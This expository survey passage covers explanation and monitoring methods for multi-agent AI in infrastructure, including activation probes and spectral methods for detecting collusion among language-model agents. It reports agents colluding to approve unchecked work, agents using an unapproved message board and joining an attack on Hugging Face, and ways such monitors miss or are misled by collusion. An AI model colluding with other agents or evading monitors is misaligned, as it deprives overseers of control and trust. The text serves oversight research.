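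Experts also have to choose the features, and they restrict each query to those they consider relevant because the work grows, in the worst case, roughly as 3^F / ln F, where F is the number of features. That is about 26,000 steps for ten features and more than a billion for twenty. In the 2022 experiments, the software answered a "when" query about four rescue robots in 31 milliseconds with such a filter, but failed to answer it within an hour without one.

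The filter is a problem when the cause is something no expert has thought of. Before July 2024, a grid engineer choosing features for a data centre would probably have included the depth and length of a voltage dip, but not the number of dips within a minute. Without that count, no method of this type could have found the explanation.

### How long the explanations get

Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds. There was no earlier method for decentralised policies, so they adapted a single-agent method as a baseline. The baseline draws a separate graph for each agent and places the graphs side by side. The table gives results for the largest version of each world, over 100 runs. The last three columns count the conditions in answers to "when" queries.

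| World | Agents | Tasks | Nodes in a Hasse diagram | Nodes in the baseline | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Baseline conditions, all "must" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Food gathering | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Doors with pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

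The software took less than a second in every case, so speed is not an obstacle. A Hasse diagram has far fewer nodes than the baseline (8 against 534), partly because it covers one run and the baseline covers all hundred. In search and rescue, all hundred diagrams were different, and together they would have about 800 nodes, more than the baseline.

Boggess and colleagues suggest showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. This works when the agents repeat themselves, but among a hundred different diagrams, none is more frequent than another. The researchers point out that these hundred diagrams had only six different arrow counts, but this is a weak sign of similarity because two diagrams with the same number of arrows can describe quite different work.

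The warehouse result is the clearest failure. The explanation for four robots and 19 tasks had 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to the robots' highly asynchronous work. The diagram is consistent with that, since it has 20 nodes and only 19 arrows, with a single arrow leading to each task. Four robots would produce this pattern if each worked through its own deliveries and never shared a task. An operator would learn more from being told that the robots work separately than from a list of 153 conditions that may matter. The baseline is arguably worse, though, because it presents 267 conditions as certain.

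So the method is most informative when agents cooperate often on tasks that have a clear end. Much infrastructure work is ongoing, such as keeping waiting times short at a traffic signal or balancing supply and demand with a battery. An engineer could define artificial tasks, such as "clear the queue at junction 4", but the explanation would then depend on those definitions. Two signals also influence each other through the cars that travel between them without completing any task together, so their logs would have no shared event to connect them.

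### What readers learned

In the study of the summaries, twenty people each saw two made with the new method and two made with the baseline. They answered three questions about each summary: which robots could do a task, which robots were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 (71 per cent) with the new summaries and 3.1 (52 per cent) with the baseline. The software had converted each Hasse diagram into a table of who did what and a list of rules about order, so participants did not see the diagrams themselves. It also showed the three most frequent plans with their likelihoods.

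The participants also rated the summaries on seven measures, including understanding, satisfaction and trust. Although accuracy rose, the ratings changed little, and only the one for completeness was significantly higher. With seven comparisons, one such result could be chance, but the 2022 study by Boggess and colleagues also found a difference only in completeness. The researchers suspect that people liked the baseline's familiar flowchart style. The participants had learned their scores before they gave the ratings, so even evidence of their own improvement did little to change their preferences. A company that chooses a control-room display by asking operators which one they like could easily choose the worse one.

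The study of query answers tested 21 participants on a simulated rescue with four robots and four tasks. Participants made more correct predictions with the new answers for all three types of query, and they rated the new answers higher on all seven measures. The extra "may" conditions did not slow participants down. The study's design probably produced part of the advantage, as in 2023. Some questions were about which tasks *could* happen next, or had "maybe" as an answer option, but the baseline's explanations never included possibilities.

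These survey results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence of how operators would perform in a control room. Boggess and colleagues recruited the participants through university mailing lists, and their average ages were about 23 and 24. Nothing in the published details suggests that any of them had run a power grid or a traffic network. The participants also had to answer questions about the robots, whereas an operator has to notice a problem and choose an override while the agents keep acting.

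Explanations might even hinder experienced users. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment by Paleja and colleagues in which people worked with an agent in Minecraft. Experts performed worse when the agent gave explanations, presumably because the extra mental load disrupted a routine that already worked. That agent followed hand-written rules, so the result may not carry over to learned policies, but it is still a reason to test explanations on working operators before relying on students' scores.

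### Which agent made the difference

A task diagram shows who did what, but an operator choosing which agent to override also needs to know whose actions matter. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, measure this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings fairly. Agent i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

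Here n is the number of agents, v(S) is the reward that a group S earns, and the sum runs over every group without agent i. The last bracket is the reward agent i adds by joining S. The weights make the total an average over all the orders in which the agents could join.

Suppose raising the pole earns 6 points and requires both robots 1 and 2, while robot 3 only watches. Whichever of robots 1 and 2 joins later adds the 6 points. Each joins later in half of all possible joining orders, so each gets 3 points and robot 3 gets none.

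The number of possible groups doubles with each added agent. Ten traffic signals form 1,024 groups, and each group needs many simulated runs because results vary by chance. The roughly 60 load points that disconnected in Virginia in 2024 would form more than 10^18 groups. Heuillet and colleagues therefore test a random sample of groups. For five agents on a desktop processor, 100 samples per agent took about an hour and 1,000 took about ten hours.

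Their most useful finding came from a game in which six agents harvest apples. One agent's value was close to zero, and recordings showed it wandering and sometimes bumping into the edge of the map. When the researchers removed it, the team's reward stayed around 450.

The values are averages over many runs, and Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that these averages cannot explain a single run or action, which is what an operator needs explained during an incident. The values also depend on what replaces an absent agent. In the apple game, values calculated with an agent that does nothing differed by 73 points on average from those calculated with an agent that acts at random. Infrastructure often has no neutral replacement. For example, a traffic signal that does nothing still shows some colour, and cars respond to it.

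Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, score each agent's importance at every moment of a run. They train a second set of agents to replace as many of the original agents' actions as possible with random ones while changing the team's reward as little as possible. The important agents are those whose actions are rarely replaced. In a simulated football attack, the highest importance score went first to the player carrying the ball, then to the one who received it and passed it on, and then to the one who scored the goal.

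To check the scores, the researchers randomised the top-scoring agent's actions and measured how much the reward changed. Their method did 11 to 118 per cent better than three rival methods, measured relative to a random choice of agent. In a battle with 27 agents, some of the rival methods did about as badly as picking an agent at random.

A moment-by-moment score could help the operator of the ten signals, who sees a jam at junction 3 but has to change signal 4. But the method measures only the size of the change in reward, not its direction, so a high score may belong to the agent the team relies on or to the one causing the trouble. Attackers could also use the scores. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the observations of the top-scoring agent, the team lost more reward than when they targeted an agent chosen by a rival method.

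The evidence from human studies is weaker for these scores than for the task summaries. Chen and colleagues showed replays with the important agents marked to 36 people. Of these, 75 per cent found the new method's choices closer to their intuition, and 58 per cent found them helpful for spotting flaws in the strategy. The survey collected opinions but did not test whether anyone understood the team better, and the Boggess studies show how far opinion and understanding can differ.

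An explanation can show how an agent's influence spreads as well as whether the agent matters. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits the effect of one action into a part that passes through the other agents' later actions and a part that passes through the environment. For example, if traffic signal 4 stays red too long, cars block junction 3, which is an effect through the environment. Signal 3 also reacts to the queue it counts, which is an effect through another agent. An operator could reduce that reaction by overriding signal 3, but would have to change signal 4 to let the blocked cars through.

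*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studies extreme events in simulated groups of language-model agents. It gives each action before the event a Shapley value, which estimates how much that action contributed to the risk, then adds up the values by time, agent and type of behaviour. In most cases a small share of the agents accounted for much of the risk. In the simulated economy, most of the risk typically built up long before the event, so an operator might have had time to act. In the stock market and the social network, it mostly formed just before the event. The method can only be applied after an event, so it can guide the design of preset rules but cannot warn an operator while the first event is unfolding. It also requires experts to name a safe alternative to each action, and a different choice could change how much of the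 risk is attributed to each action.

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to have a language model read the log of a failed run and name the agent at fault. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such methods have correctly identified the agent less than 55 per cent of the time on a standard benchmark. The paper's own method, which needs no reruns, expresses the group's outcome as a formula, raises all the agents' inputs together from a baseline to their real values, and adds up each agent's effect along the way. The researchers used it to divide credit for the online attention to a topic among 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky. The most-followed tenth of users received 24 per cent of the credit. That share was 48 per cent when the researchers used only 100 users from a pool of highly visible ones.

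The comparison is a warning against studying only the most prominent agents. In Virginia, the loss was large because many modest sites disconnected together. But the method would be hard to apply there, because it needs a smooth formula for the outcome and the data centres' dip counters act in abrupt steps. The researchers also state that a large share of the credit does not prove that an agent caused the outcome.

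### Explaining a plan before the work begins

Most of these methods explain agents to an observer, but *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pandya, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) explains a joint plan to a person who will take part in it. The method groups recorded runs into strategies, then finds each strategy's landmarks, the situations that every run of that strategy passes through. The person sees pictures of the landmarks with short captions, which ChatGPT wrote from descriptions of the positions.

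The researchers tested this with two simulated tasks. In a maze, one player has to stand on a button to open a door while the other fetches a jewel. In a navigation task, three agents have to reach their goals without colliding. They recruited 49 people and analysed data from 43, with 7 to 14 in each group.

In the maze, people who saw landmarks finished their first game faster than people with no explanation, while a plain video gave no significant advantage. In the navigation task, all forms of explanation helped. People who saw landmarks tried more alternative strategies than people without explanations, who tended to repeat their first strategy. Because these results measure what people did, they are better evidence for operators than quiz scores or ratings.

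The maze results came from a planner that moves the robot from one landmark to the next. Pandya and colleagues used it to replace a learned policy that was so unreliable that, with one strategy, the robot completed the game with only a quarter of the people in a pilot test. The explanation matched the robot's behaviour because the researchers had built the robot to follow the landmarks. A summary of a learned policy is not guaranteed to match what the robot does.

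In the maze, people also followed the robot's suggested strategy more often when they saw landmark pictures than when they saw a video. This is useful when the person is the robot's teammate, but it could be a risk when the person is its supervisor, because a clear explanation of a bad plan might make them slower to override it.

At the end, each person played with a new robot that chose a strategy at random without announcing it. The earlier explanations did not measurably change how quickly the pair finished. Everyone had practised the same maze several times by then, which may have hidden a benefit. Operators would face a similar change of partner whenever a company retrained its agents, and they might need a new explanation each time.

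## Reading group behaviour from the agents' internal states

Task summaries and importance scores are based on agents' recorded actions. Language-model agents also leave messages that people can read, but neither the actions nor the messages reliably show whether a group is coordinating.

Agents sometimes produce too much text for investigators to read. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of text became an obstacle for METR, the organisation that investigated.

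Agents can also coordinate without writing about it. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that had to check each other's work even though a software bug kept them from sending enough of it. Sometimes an agent approved the work anyway. The researchers counted collusion by at least one agent in 229 of 480 rounds, but an AI judge found explicit coordination in only 2 of those.

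Conversely, matching actions can wrongly suggest that agents influence each other. Two traffic signals with the same policy will often turn green together even though neither influences the other.

Researchers have therefore started to study the models' activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network produces as it runs. They can record these numbers and use them to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the model, such as whether it is being deceptive. The probe learns a weight for each number from labelled examples. To score a new case, it multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results.

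### One score per agent, one alarm per group

Rose and colleagues trained their probes on simulated committee meetings, in which four language-model agents discuss two options and vote. They wrote 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance, and ran each one twice. In one run all four agents were honest. In the other, the researchers secretly told two agents to push a particular option and gave them a private channel. They kept 36 of the 50 collusion runs, discarding those in which the two agents did not both vote as instructed or showed no sign of coordinating.

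The researchers recorded each agent's activations at the end of its public statements, in five layers near the middle of the network. An agent's score is s = z · d, where z is its list of activations, adjusted to a common scale, and d is the list of weights that best separates colluders from honest agents. A higher score means that the agent's internal state looks more like a colluder's. The researchers then compared five rules for turning the four agents' data into one figure for the group:

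- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score.
- Deception Split takes the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest.
- The Asymmetry Probe is a second classifier, which uses the scores' variance, range and average together with the Deception Split.
- Sorted Concatenation puts the agents' full activations in order of score and trains a classifier on all of them together.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over all pairs.

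Suppose the agents in a meeting with collusion score 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and −0.2. In an honest meeting, one forceful agent scores 2.1 and the others score 0.1, 0 and −0.2. Peak Suspicion wrongly ranks the honest meeting as more suspicious, by 2.1 to 2.0. Deception Split ranks them correctly, by 1.8 to 1.2. But if only one colluder had a high score, the other's low score would pull down the average used in Deception Split, and Peak Suspicion might do better.

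Both rules follow from a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the scores are with and without collusion. For Deception Split, assume that honest scores vary independently around a common average with standard deviation σ, and that collusion raises two of the four by the same amount. For the pair and the amount that fit best, the ratio is exp(S²/2σ²), where S is the Deception Split. With σ = 0.5, the ratio is about 650 for the meeting with collusion and 18 for the honest one. Even the honest meeting's ratio is well above 1, because the calculation uses the most suspicious pair. An operator therefore has to set the alarm threshold using runs known to be honest.

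The best rule depends on how many agents collude and how much each one's score rises, which an operator doesn't know beforehand. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case.

### How well the alarms worked

The researchers applied the probes from the committee meetings to new tasks without retraining them. One set of tests covered six kinds of group work, including code review, stock analysis and news writing. In another, two players at a blackjack table hid information about the cards in ordinary conversation.

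The table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen run with collusion a higher score than a randomly chosen honest run. Random guessing would have an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Group work, best rule | Group work, worst rule | Blackjack, best rule | Blackjack, worst rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
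| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The columns for the best rule somewhat overstate performance, because an operator would have to choose a rule before seeing the results. Activation Alignment was the worst rule for group work with three of the models but the best with GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS figures cover only three of the six kinds of group work, because its agents refused or failed to collude in the other three.

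In the blackjack games, Rose and colleagues compared the probes with language models that read the conversation. Qwen3 32B caught 1 of the 20 games with collusion. Without any hint of what to look for, Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, flagged every game, including the honest ones. It caught 11 of the 20 when given examples from the committee meetings, which the probes were also trained on, and all 20 when given examples of similar card games, with no false alarms in either case. So probes look more useful when an operator doesn't know what kind of collusion to expect. Otherwise, a capable language model reading the conversation may be enough.

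The AUROC figures understate the problem of false alarms. With Llama-3.1 70B and a threshold that allowed 1 per cent of honest runs to raise an alarm, the best rule caught only 38 per cent of the collusion in group work. If an operator monitored 100,000 runs and 100 of them involved collusion, these rates would produce 38 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The 1 per cent figure is rough, because the group-work tests had only 36 honest runs and a single false alarm would be almost 3 per cent of them.

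Rose and colleagues suggest collecting evidence over many rounds instead. Each round would produce a factor that averages at most 1 if nobody colludes, and the monitor would multiply these factors together. By Ville's inequality, if nobody colludes, the product has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however long the monitor runs. The researchers leave large-scale testing for future work.

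### Collusion that nobody asked for

In the committee, group-work and blackjack tests, the researchers had told the colluders to collude. The probes did much worse with agents that had no such instruction but approved work they could not check. Three of the five rules were no better than chance, while the other two, Activation Alignment and Sorted Concatenation, reached 0.64 and 0.73. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these approvals may have been poor judgement, in which case there was no collusion to detect. They also imitated the message board from the Hugging Face incident, but in 1,152 runs only four agents posted a solution for others to use, too few to support a conclusion.

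The probes may have partly learned to recognise an instruction to collude. Colluders and honest agents had different instructions, and traces of these could remain in their activations even though everyone received the same final question. The researchers trained a probe to tell apart two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, but this check cannot rule out the possibility because neither half had instructions to collude. The probes probably didn't rely on particular words, since the researchers varied the wording and the probes still worked on quite different tasks.

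Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen3 agents, two of them colluding, the best rule reached an AUROC of about 0.64 in group work and Peak Suspicion reached only 0.51, although every rule remained nearly perfect in blackjack. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated had a smaller effect, lowering the AUROC of four rules by 0.03 to 0.07 and raising that of Activation Alignment.

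### Splitting a group where its links are weakest

In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) look for groups of agents without using labelled examples of collusion. They record the agents' activations many times and estimate the mutual information between each pair, which is how much knowing one agent's internal state reduces uncertainty about the other's. They then build a graph with agents as nodes and mutual information as the strength of each link. A spectral method, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix, splits the graph where the links are weakest.

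Suppose four agents, A to D, each control a battery on the same grid, and their coupling is as follows:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

Splitting the agents into two groups with the least total coupling between them would often separate one weakly linked agent from the rest. Berg and colleagues therefore use the normalised cut, which divides the coupling between the two groups by each group's total coupling and adds the two results. Here each agent's total coupling is 1, so a pair's total is 2.

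- Separating A and C from B and D cuts four links of 0.1, which gives 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4.
- Either of the other ways to form two pairs cuts two links of 0.8 and two of 0.1, which gives 1.8/2 + 1.8/2 = 1.8.
- Separating one agent from the other three gives 1/1 + 1/3, or about 1.33.

The best split puts A with C and B with D. Four agents have seven possible splits, but sixty have more than 5 × 10^17, too many to check one by one. The method instead forms the matrix L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2), where M is the coupling table, D is the diagonal matrix of the agents' totals and I is the identity matrix. In this example the matrix D equals I, so L is I − M.

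An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one for each agent, that L only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector is (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives every agent the same value. The next eigenvalue is 0.4, with the eigenvector (1, −1, 1, −1). For agent A, multiplying by L gives 1 − [0.1 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1)] = 0.4, which is the eigenvalue times A's entry of 1. The signs of the entries give the two groups, A and C (positive) and B and D (negative). With less regular couplings, the shortcut finds a good split but not always the best one.

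The calculation produces a split even if there are no real groups, so the operator should compare the average coupling within the groups with the average between them. In the example, the ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8. If the ratio is close to 1, the split is little evidence of real groups.

### Coupling or shared information?

Berg and colleagues tested the method on twelve agents, each a small network. Reinforcement learning had taught them to match actions within three groups of four, with a bonus for matching a particular partner. The first split separated one group from the other two in four of five trials and misplaced one agent in the fifth. Further splits found all six pairs of partners every time. When the researchers swapped two agents between groups during training, the reward dipped briefly and recovered, but the splits showed the new groups in all five trials.

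As a control, twelve other agents learned separately to copy a fixed rule for their group. Agents in the same group agreed on 98 per cent of their actions, so sorting them by behaviour produced three apparent coalitions. Their internal states showed no such groups (the ratio was 1.01). But the researchers had given each agent its own random input during this measurement. Agents that receive independent inputs and exchange no messages have unrelated internal states whatever they have learned, so this result was almost guaranteed. When all the agents received the same input, the false groups appeared in their internal states too.

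In the successful tests, members of a group received the same target as part of their input, so their internal states would have been related even if they had learned nothing about one another. Measuring the same networks before training would show how much of the coupling came from the shared targets. So far, the experiments show that the method can recover which agents receive the same information, but they are weaker evidence that it can recognise a coalition that forms through learning. This distinction matters because agents on a real grid constantly receive the same information, such as frequency, weather and prices.

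Berg and colleagues also tried the method on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. They gave it descriptions of four people and used its activations at each name in place of separate agents. The split matched the described teams in all five trials, even when the text mentioned only who worked with whom. When the text also named teams that conflicted with who worked together, the split followed the team names. Instructions that tell an agent which team it is on could therefore hide from the method whom it actually works with. Berg and colleagues recommend using the method to choose groups for closer inspection, not as proof of collusion or intent.

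### Finding a group and understanding it

A probe alarm means that a run resembles the collusion in the training examples, and a spectral split lists the members of a possible group, but neither shows what the group is doing. Batteries A and C might be sharing work to protect an overloaded cable, or holding back power to raise its price, and the coupling table could be the same in both cases. An operator who knows only that the group exists can watch it or stop it, but needs to understand what its members are doing now to choose a new task or priority for them.

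Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025), in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, propose a research agenda that could help explain group behaviour through mechanistic interpretability, the study of which components inside a network cause a behaviour and how. They want researchers to measure individual agents, the information that passes between them and the state of the whole system. The failures they want to explain include toxic agreement, in which agents repeat and amplify each other's harmful statements, and groupthink, in which pressure to conform suppresses sound objections.

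To find a cause, researchers can use activation patching, which means copying a component's activations from one run into another and checking whether the outcome changes. Lee and colleagues would record the findings on a "mechanism card". The card would list the components involved, the evidence for each, how information moves between agents, testable predictions, recommended places to intervene and whether the intervention worked.

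Lee and colleagues illustrate their proposal with two agents that drift into agreeing to exclude a group of people from a forum. In this example, the cause is a component in one agent that copies the other's last harmful word, and weakening it prevents the decision. To make such a repair last, researchers would first adjust the activations temporarily, then retrain a small number of the component's weights and test the result under stress. Lee and colleagues expect the work to require a lot of computation for large groups, and they don't know how well a mechanism found in one system will apply to another.

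The same approach could show what the collusion probes detect. Researchers could weaken the pattern that a probe relies on and see whether the agents stop colluding. If they keep colluding, the probe may be detecting only the instructions they were given.

### Distinctions without a human description

Pierucci and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people may not be able to understand everything they find. Most probes start from a human category such as deception, so they mainly find distinctions that people already make. A model might also use distinctions that no human concept adequately describes. Pierucci and colleagues call these xeno-representations and the study of them xeno-interpretability. Researchers might be able to locate such a distinction, measure it and change the model's behaviour by altering it without being able to say what it represents.

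Part of their case is a counting argument. Finite descriptions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a network had infinitely many possible internal states, there would be more ways to divide them into two classes than there are whole numbers, so some divisions would have no description. A real network has a finite number of states, N, so there are 2^N ways to divide them. Each division has a description in principle, but most of these descriptions would be too long to use.

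This shows that indescribable distinctions are possible, but not that models use any. Nearly all the divisions are arbitrary, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show which ones a model uses. Their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. A real one would be hard to confirm, because a failure to describe something may mean only that nobody has found the right words yet.

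The objection is more worrying for agents that train together. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents started with ordinary language and drifted away from it when their reward depended only on the task. The agents' internal distinctions might also adapt to their partners instead of to human readers. An operator would then face what Pierucci and colleagues call double opacity, with too many interactions to follow and internal states that nobody can put into words. The operator could still use an unnamed pattern to trigger a preset stop if tests showed that it reliably came before trouble.

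### Who can look inside

These methods require access to the activations of every agent in the group. Rose and colleagues expect that this access could be available to a company running its own agents or to evaluators testing a system before release. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose weights can be downloaded, also has it. The provider of a closed model can monitor activations on its own servers, but its customers usually can't.

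Infrastructure agents often have different owners, as the data centres in Virginia do. If learning agents replaced the fixed controls there, a grid operator would have to ask many companies for internal data that they might consider confidential.

As a partial solution, each owner could run a probe and send the grid operator only the score. Peak Suspicion, Deception Split and the Asymmetry Probe need only these scores, but Sorted Concatenation, Activation Alignment and the spectral method need the activations themselves. Scores from different models would first need a common scale. The operator would also have to trust owners to report their scores honestly, even when an owner profits from the collusion.

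## How well operators follow many agents at once

An explanation or an alarm helps only if the operator has time to look at it. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider it impractical to set a universal limit because fan-out varies so much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour.

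The number of agents one person can look after in a particular job depends roughly on how long each agent can work alone and how long it then needs attention. If an agent can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can look after ten agents in turn. If it needs two minutes, the same person can manage only five. This calculation assumes that the agents need help at different moments. When one event makes all ten need help at once, as in the Waymo backlog, the last agent waits nine minutes. The calculation also assumes that the operator can see which agent needs help and what is wrong with it, which is often the hard part.

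### Four icons or 800 dots

A display can save the operator's attention by showing the group instead of its members. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared two displays in a simulation where one person supervises four collectives of 200 drones each. Each collective looks for the best new base nearby, much as a bee colony looks for a nest. Drones that find a site return and recruit others. Once 30 per cent of a collective favours a site, its members start to commit to it, and at 50 per cent the collective moves there. The operator can send more drones to investigate a site, tell a collective to abandon one, or order the move as soon as support reaches 30 per cent.

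One display showed all 800 drones as coloured dots. The other replaced the dots with one icon for each collective, with four panels that grew brighter as more drones explored, favoured a site, committed to it or moved. While people worked, an experimenter asked them about once a minute what was happening (which collectives are investigating site 3?), what it meant (which one has majority support for site 7?) or what would happen next (will support for site 1 fall?).

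| Questions about | Correct with every drone shown | Correct with only the collectives shown |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening | 59% | 92% |
| What it means | 72% | 88% |
| What comes next | 65% | 90% |
| All questions | 65% | 90% |

The two groups of 28 people came from different universities and took part in separate experiments with different software, so the display may not account for the whole gap. Users of the collective display also needed information that the icons didn't show. They kept so many information windows open that their screens were slightly more cluttered than the screens with 800 dots, and they reported higher mental demand.

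The sites that the collectives chose had an average value of 92 with the collective display and 90 with the other, where the best possible site scored 100. The difference was not statistically significant. People who got a third of the questions wrong still ended up with good sites, presumably because the drones were already good at finding them. An operator can get a good result without knowing much about what a group is doing if the group does well by default, but that lack of knowledge becomes a problem when the group does badly.

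Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, went on to test both displays with two kinds of collective, one that could build a consensus by itself and one that relied on the operator to build it. No combination was best on every measure. Results were also mixed in earlier work that they review. When people had to predict where a swarm would go, they did about equally well whether they saw every robot's position or a single ellipse drawn around the group. In another experiment, people had to guide a swarm to one place while avoiding others, and they did worse with summary displays.

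A summary may be the wrong choice for finding faults. Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still want access to individual robots when they diagnose a fault. On the road with ten signals, an operator who saw only the average waiting time could tell that there was a jam somewhere, but not that signal 4 was causing the queue at junction 3. In Virginia, a display of total data-centre demand would have given no warning before the loss of 1,500 megawatts in 2024. Operators probably need the summary to notice trouble, the details to choose what to override, and a quick way to switch between them.

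### When the number of agents changes

Most experiments keep group size fixed. In real operations, robots fail or join midway, and the number of agents that need watching can change within seconds. Hunt and colleagues studied the effect of such changes on 34 people recruited online. Each person watched seven-second clips of drones flying across a screen. Partway through, one drone vanished, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. The researchers varied the number of drones from clip to clip and compared each result with clips where the number had stayed the same.

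When the group shrank by two, people reported a workload equal to or higher than in the unchanged clips, as if they still felt some of the earlier effort. When it grew by two, they reported an equal or lower workload. Accuracy barely changed in either case. When the group changed by eight, this workload pattern disappeared, but accuracy fell after every increase and rose after every decrease. One participant described feeling stressed and performing worse when a clip with many drones followed one with few.

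Small changes had modest effects, and software could spot a missing drone. Still, the large jumps resemble what happens in infrastructure, where a grid operator watching a handful of alarms may suddenly have sixty sites to think about. Workload ratings may not show that the operator's accuracy has dropped. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding agents gradually and using larger changes to clear the leftover workload. The second suggestion makes sense only when the group is shrinking, since large increases made people less accurate.

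### One commander and a hundred robots

In November 2021, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the last field exercise of one of its programmes in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. One person at a time commanded more than a hundred flying and ground robots, some real and some simulated, and controlled both kinds in the same way. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

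Before each mission, the team prepared a plan of preset tactics, such as inspecting the outside of a building or exploring its interior. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, launched parts of the plan and added more tactics as information came in. Software chose suitable robots near the target, and each robot worked out its own route, so the commander did not steer any of them. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback in American football, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

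To estimate workload, the researchers fitted the commander with a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and put a noise meter on the table. Separate neural networks turned these signals into estimates of cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. Every five seconds, the software combined these estimates with a value for visual workload into an overall score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

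Several of these inputs were makeshift. Nobody could wear the eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers used an average value for visual workload from a model of a person supervising a single simulated aircraft. That value stayed the same even when there was suddenly more to see, so the score may have missed some peaks. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values based on the good ones. Adams and colleagues also think stress inflated the estimates of physical workload by raising heart rate and breathing.

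Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range, or about half an hour in seventeen hours. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest unbroken stretch lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. But on the day when visitors watched and the team launched everything at once, the rate was 16 per cent in the first 35 minutes.

Some of the worst moments of overload came when the commander was trying to find out what state the group was in. The highest score of the exercise came during the visitors' day, when the commander was trying to work out which robots were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their task or been put out of action. Another overload of more than three and a half minutes came while the commander worked out how many robots were still active. Issuing many orders also caused overload. The number of robots does not explain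 the peaks very well. The longest overload came on a day of network failures, while the commander was trying to get a restarted system working with 30 simulated robots. Half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated robots at work and mostly stayed in the normal range.

A lack of information also delayed an override on the day of the network failures. The wind was stronger than the team had ever flown in. At 13:31 the commander launched a plan with real drones, but the display received no data on their positions. Almost immediately, drones of an older type began to fall from the sky. Colleagues asked the commander to bring back the others of that type, but the commander couldn't do so until the data returned, and started ordering them home at 13:37.

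### Why finishing the mission is weak evidence

Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions. This is good evidence that one person can direct such a group, but much weaker evidence that the person understands it. The experimenter asked for ratings of workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes, but nobody asked the commander which robots were doing what, or what they would do next. There is therefore no score to compare with the 65 and 90 per cent from the experiment with the collectives.

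The robots' abilities also compensated for gaps in the commander's knowledge. They avoided obstacles, tried to get around blockages, and flew back by themselves when the exercise's mock enemies put them out of action. A commander who had lost track of a dozen robots could still have finished the mission.

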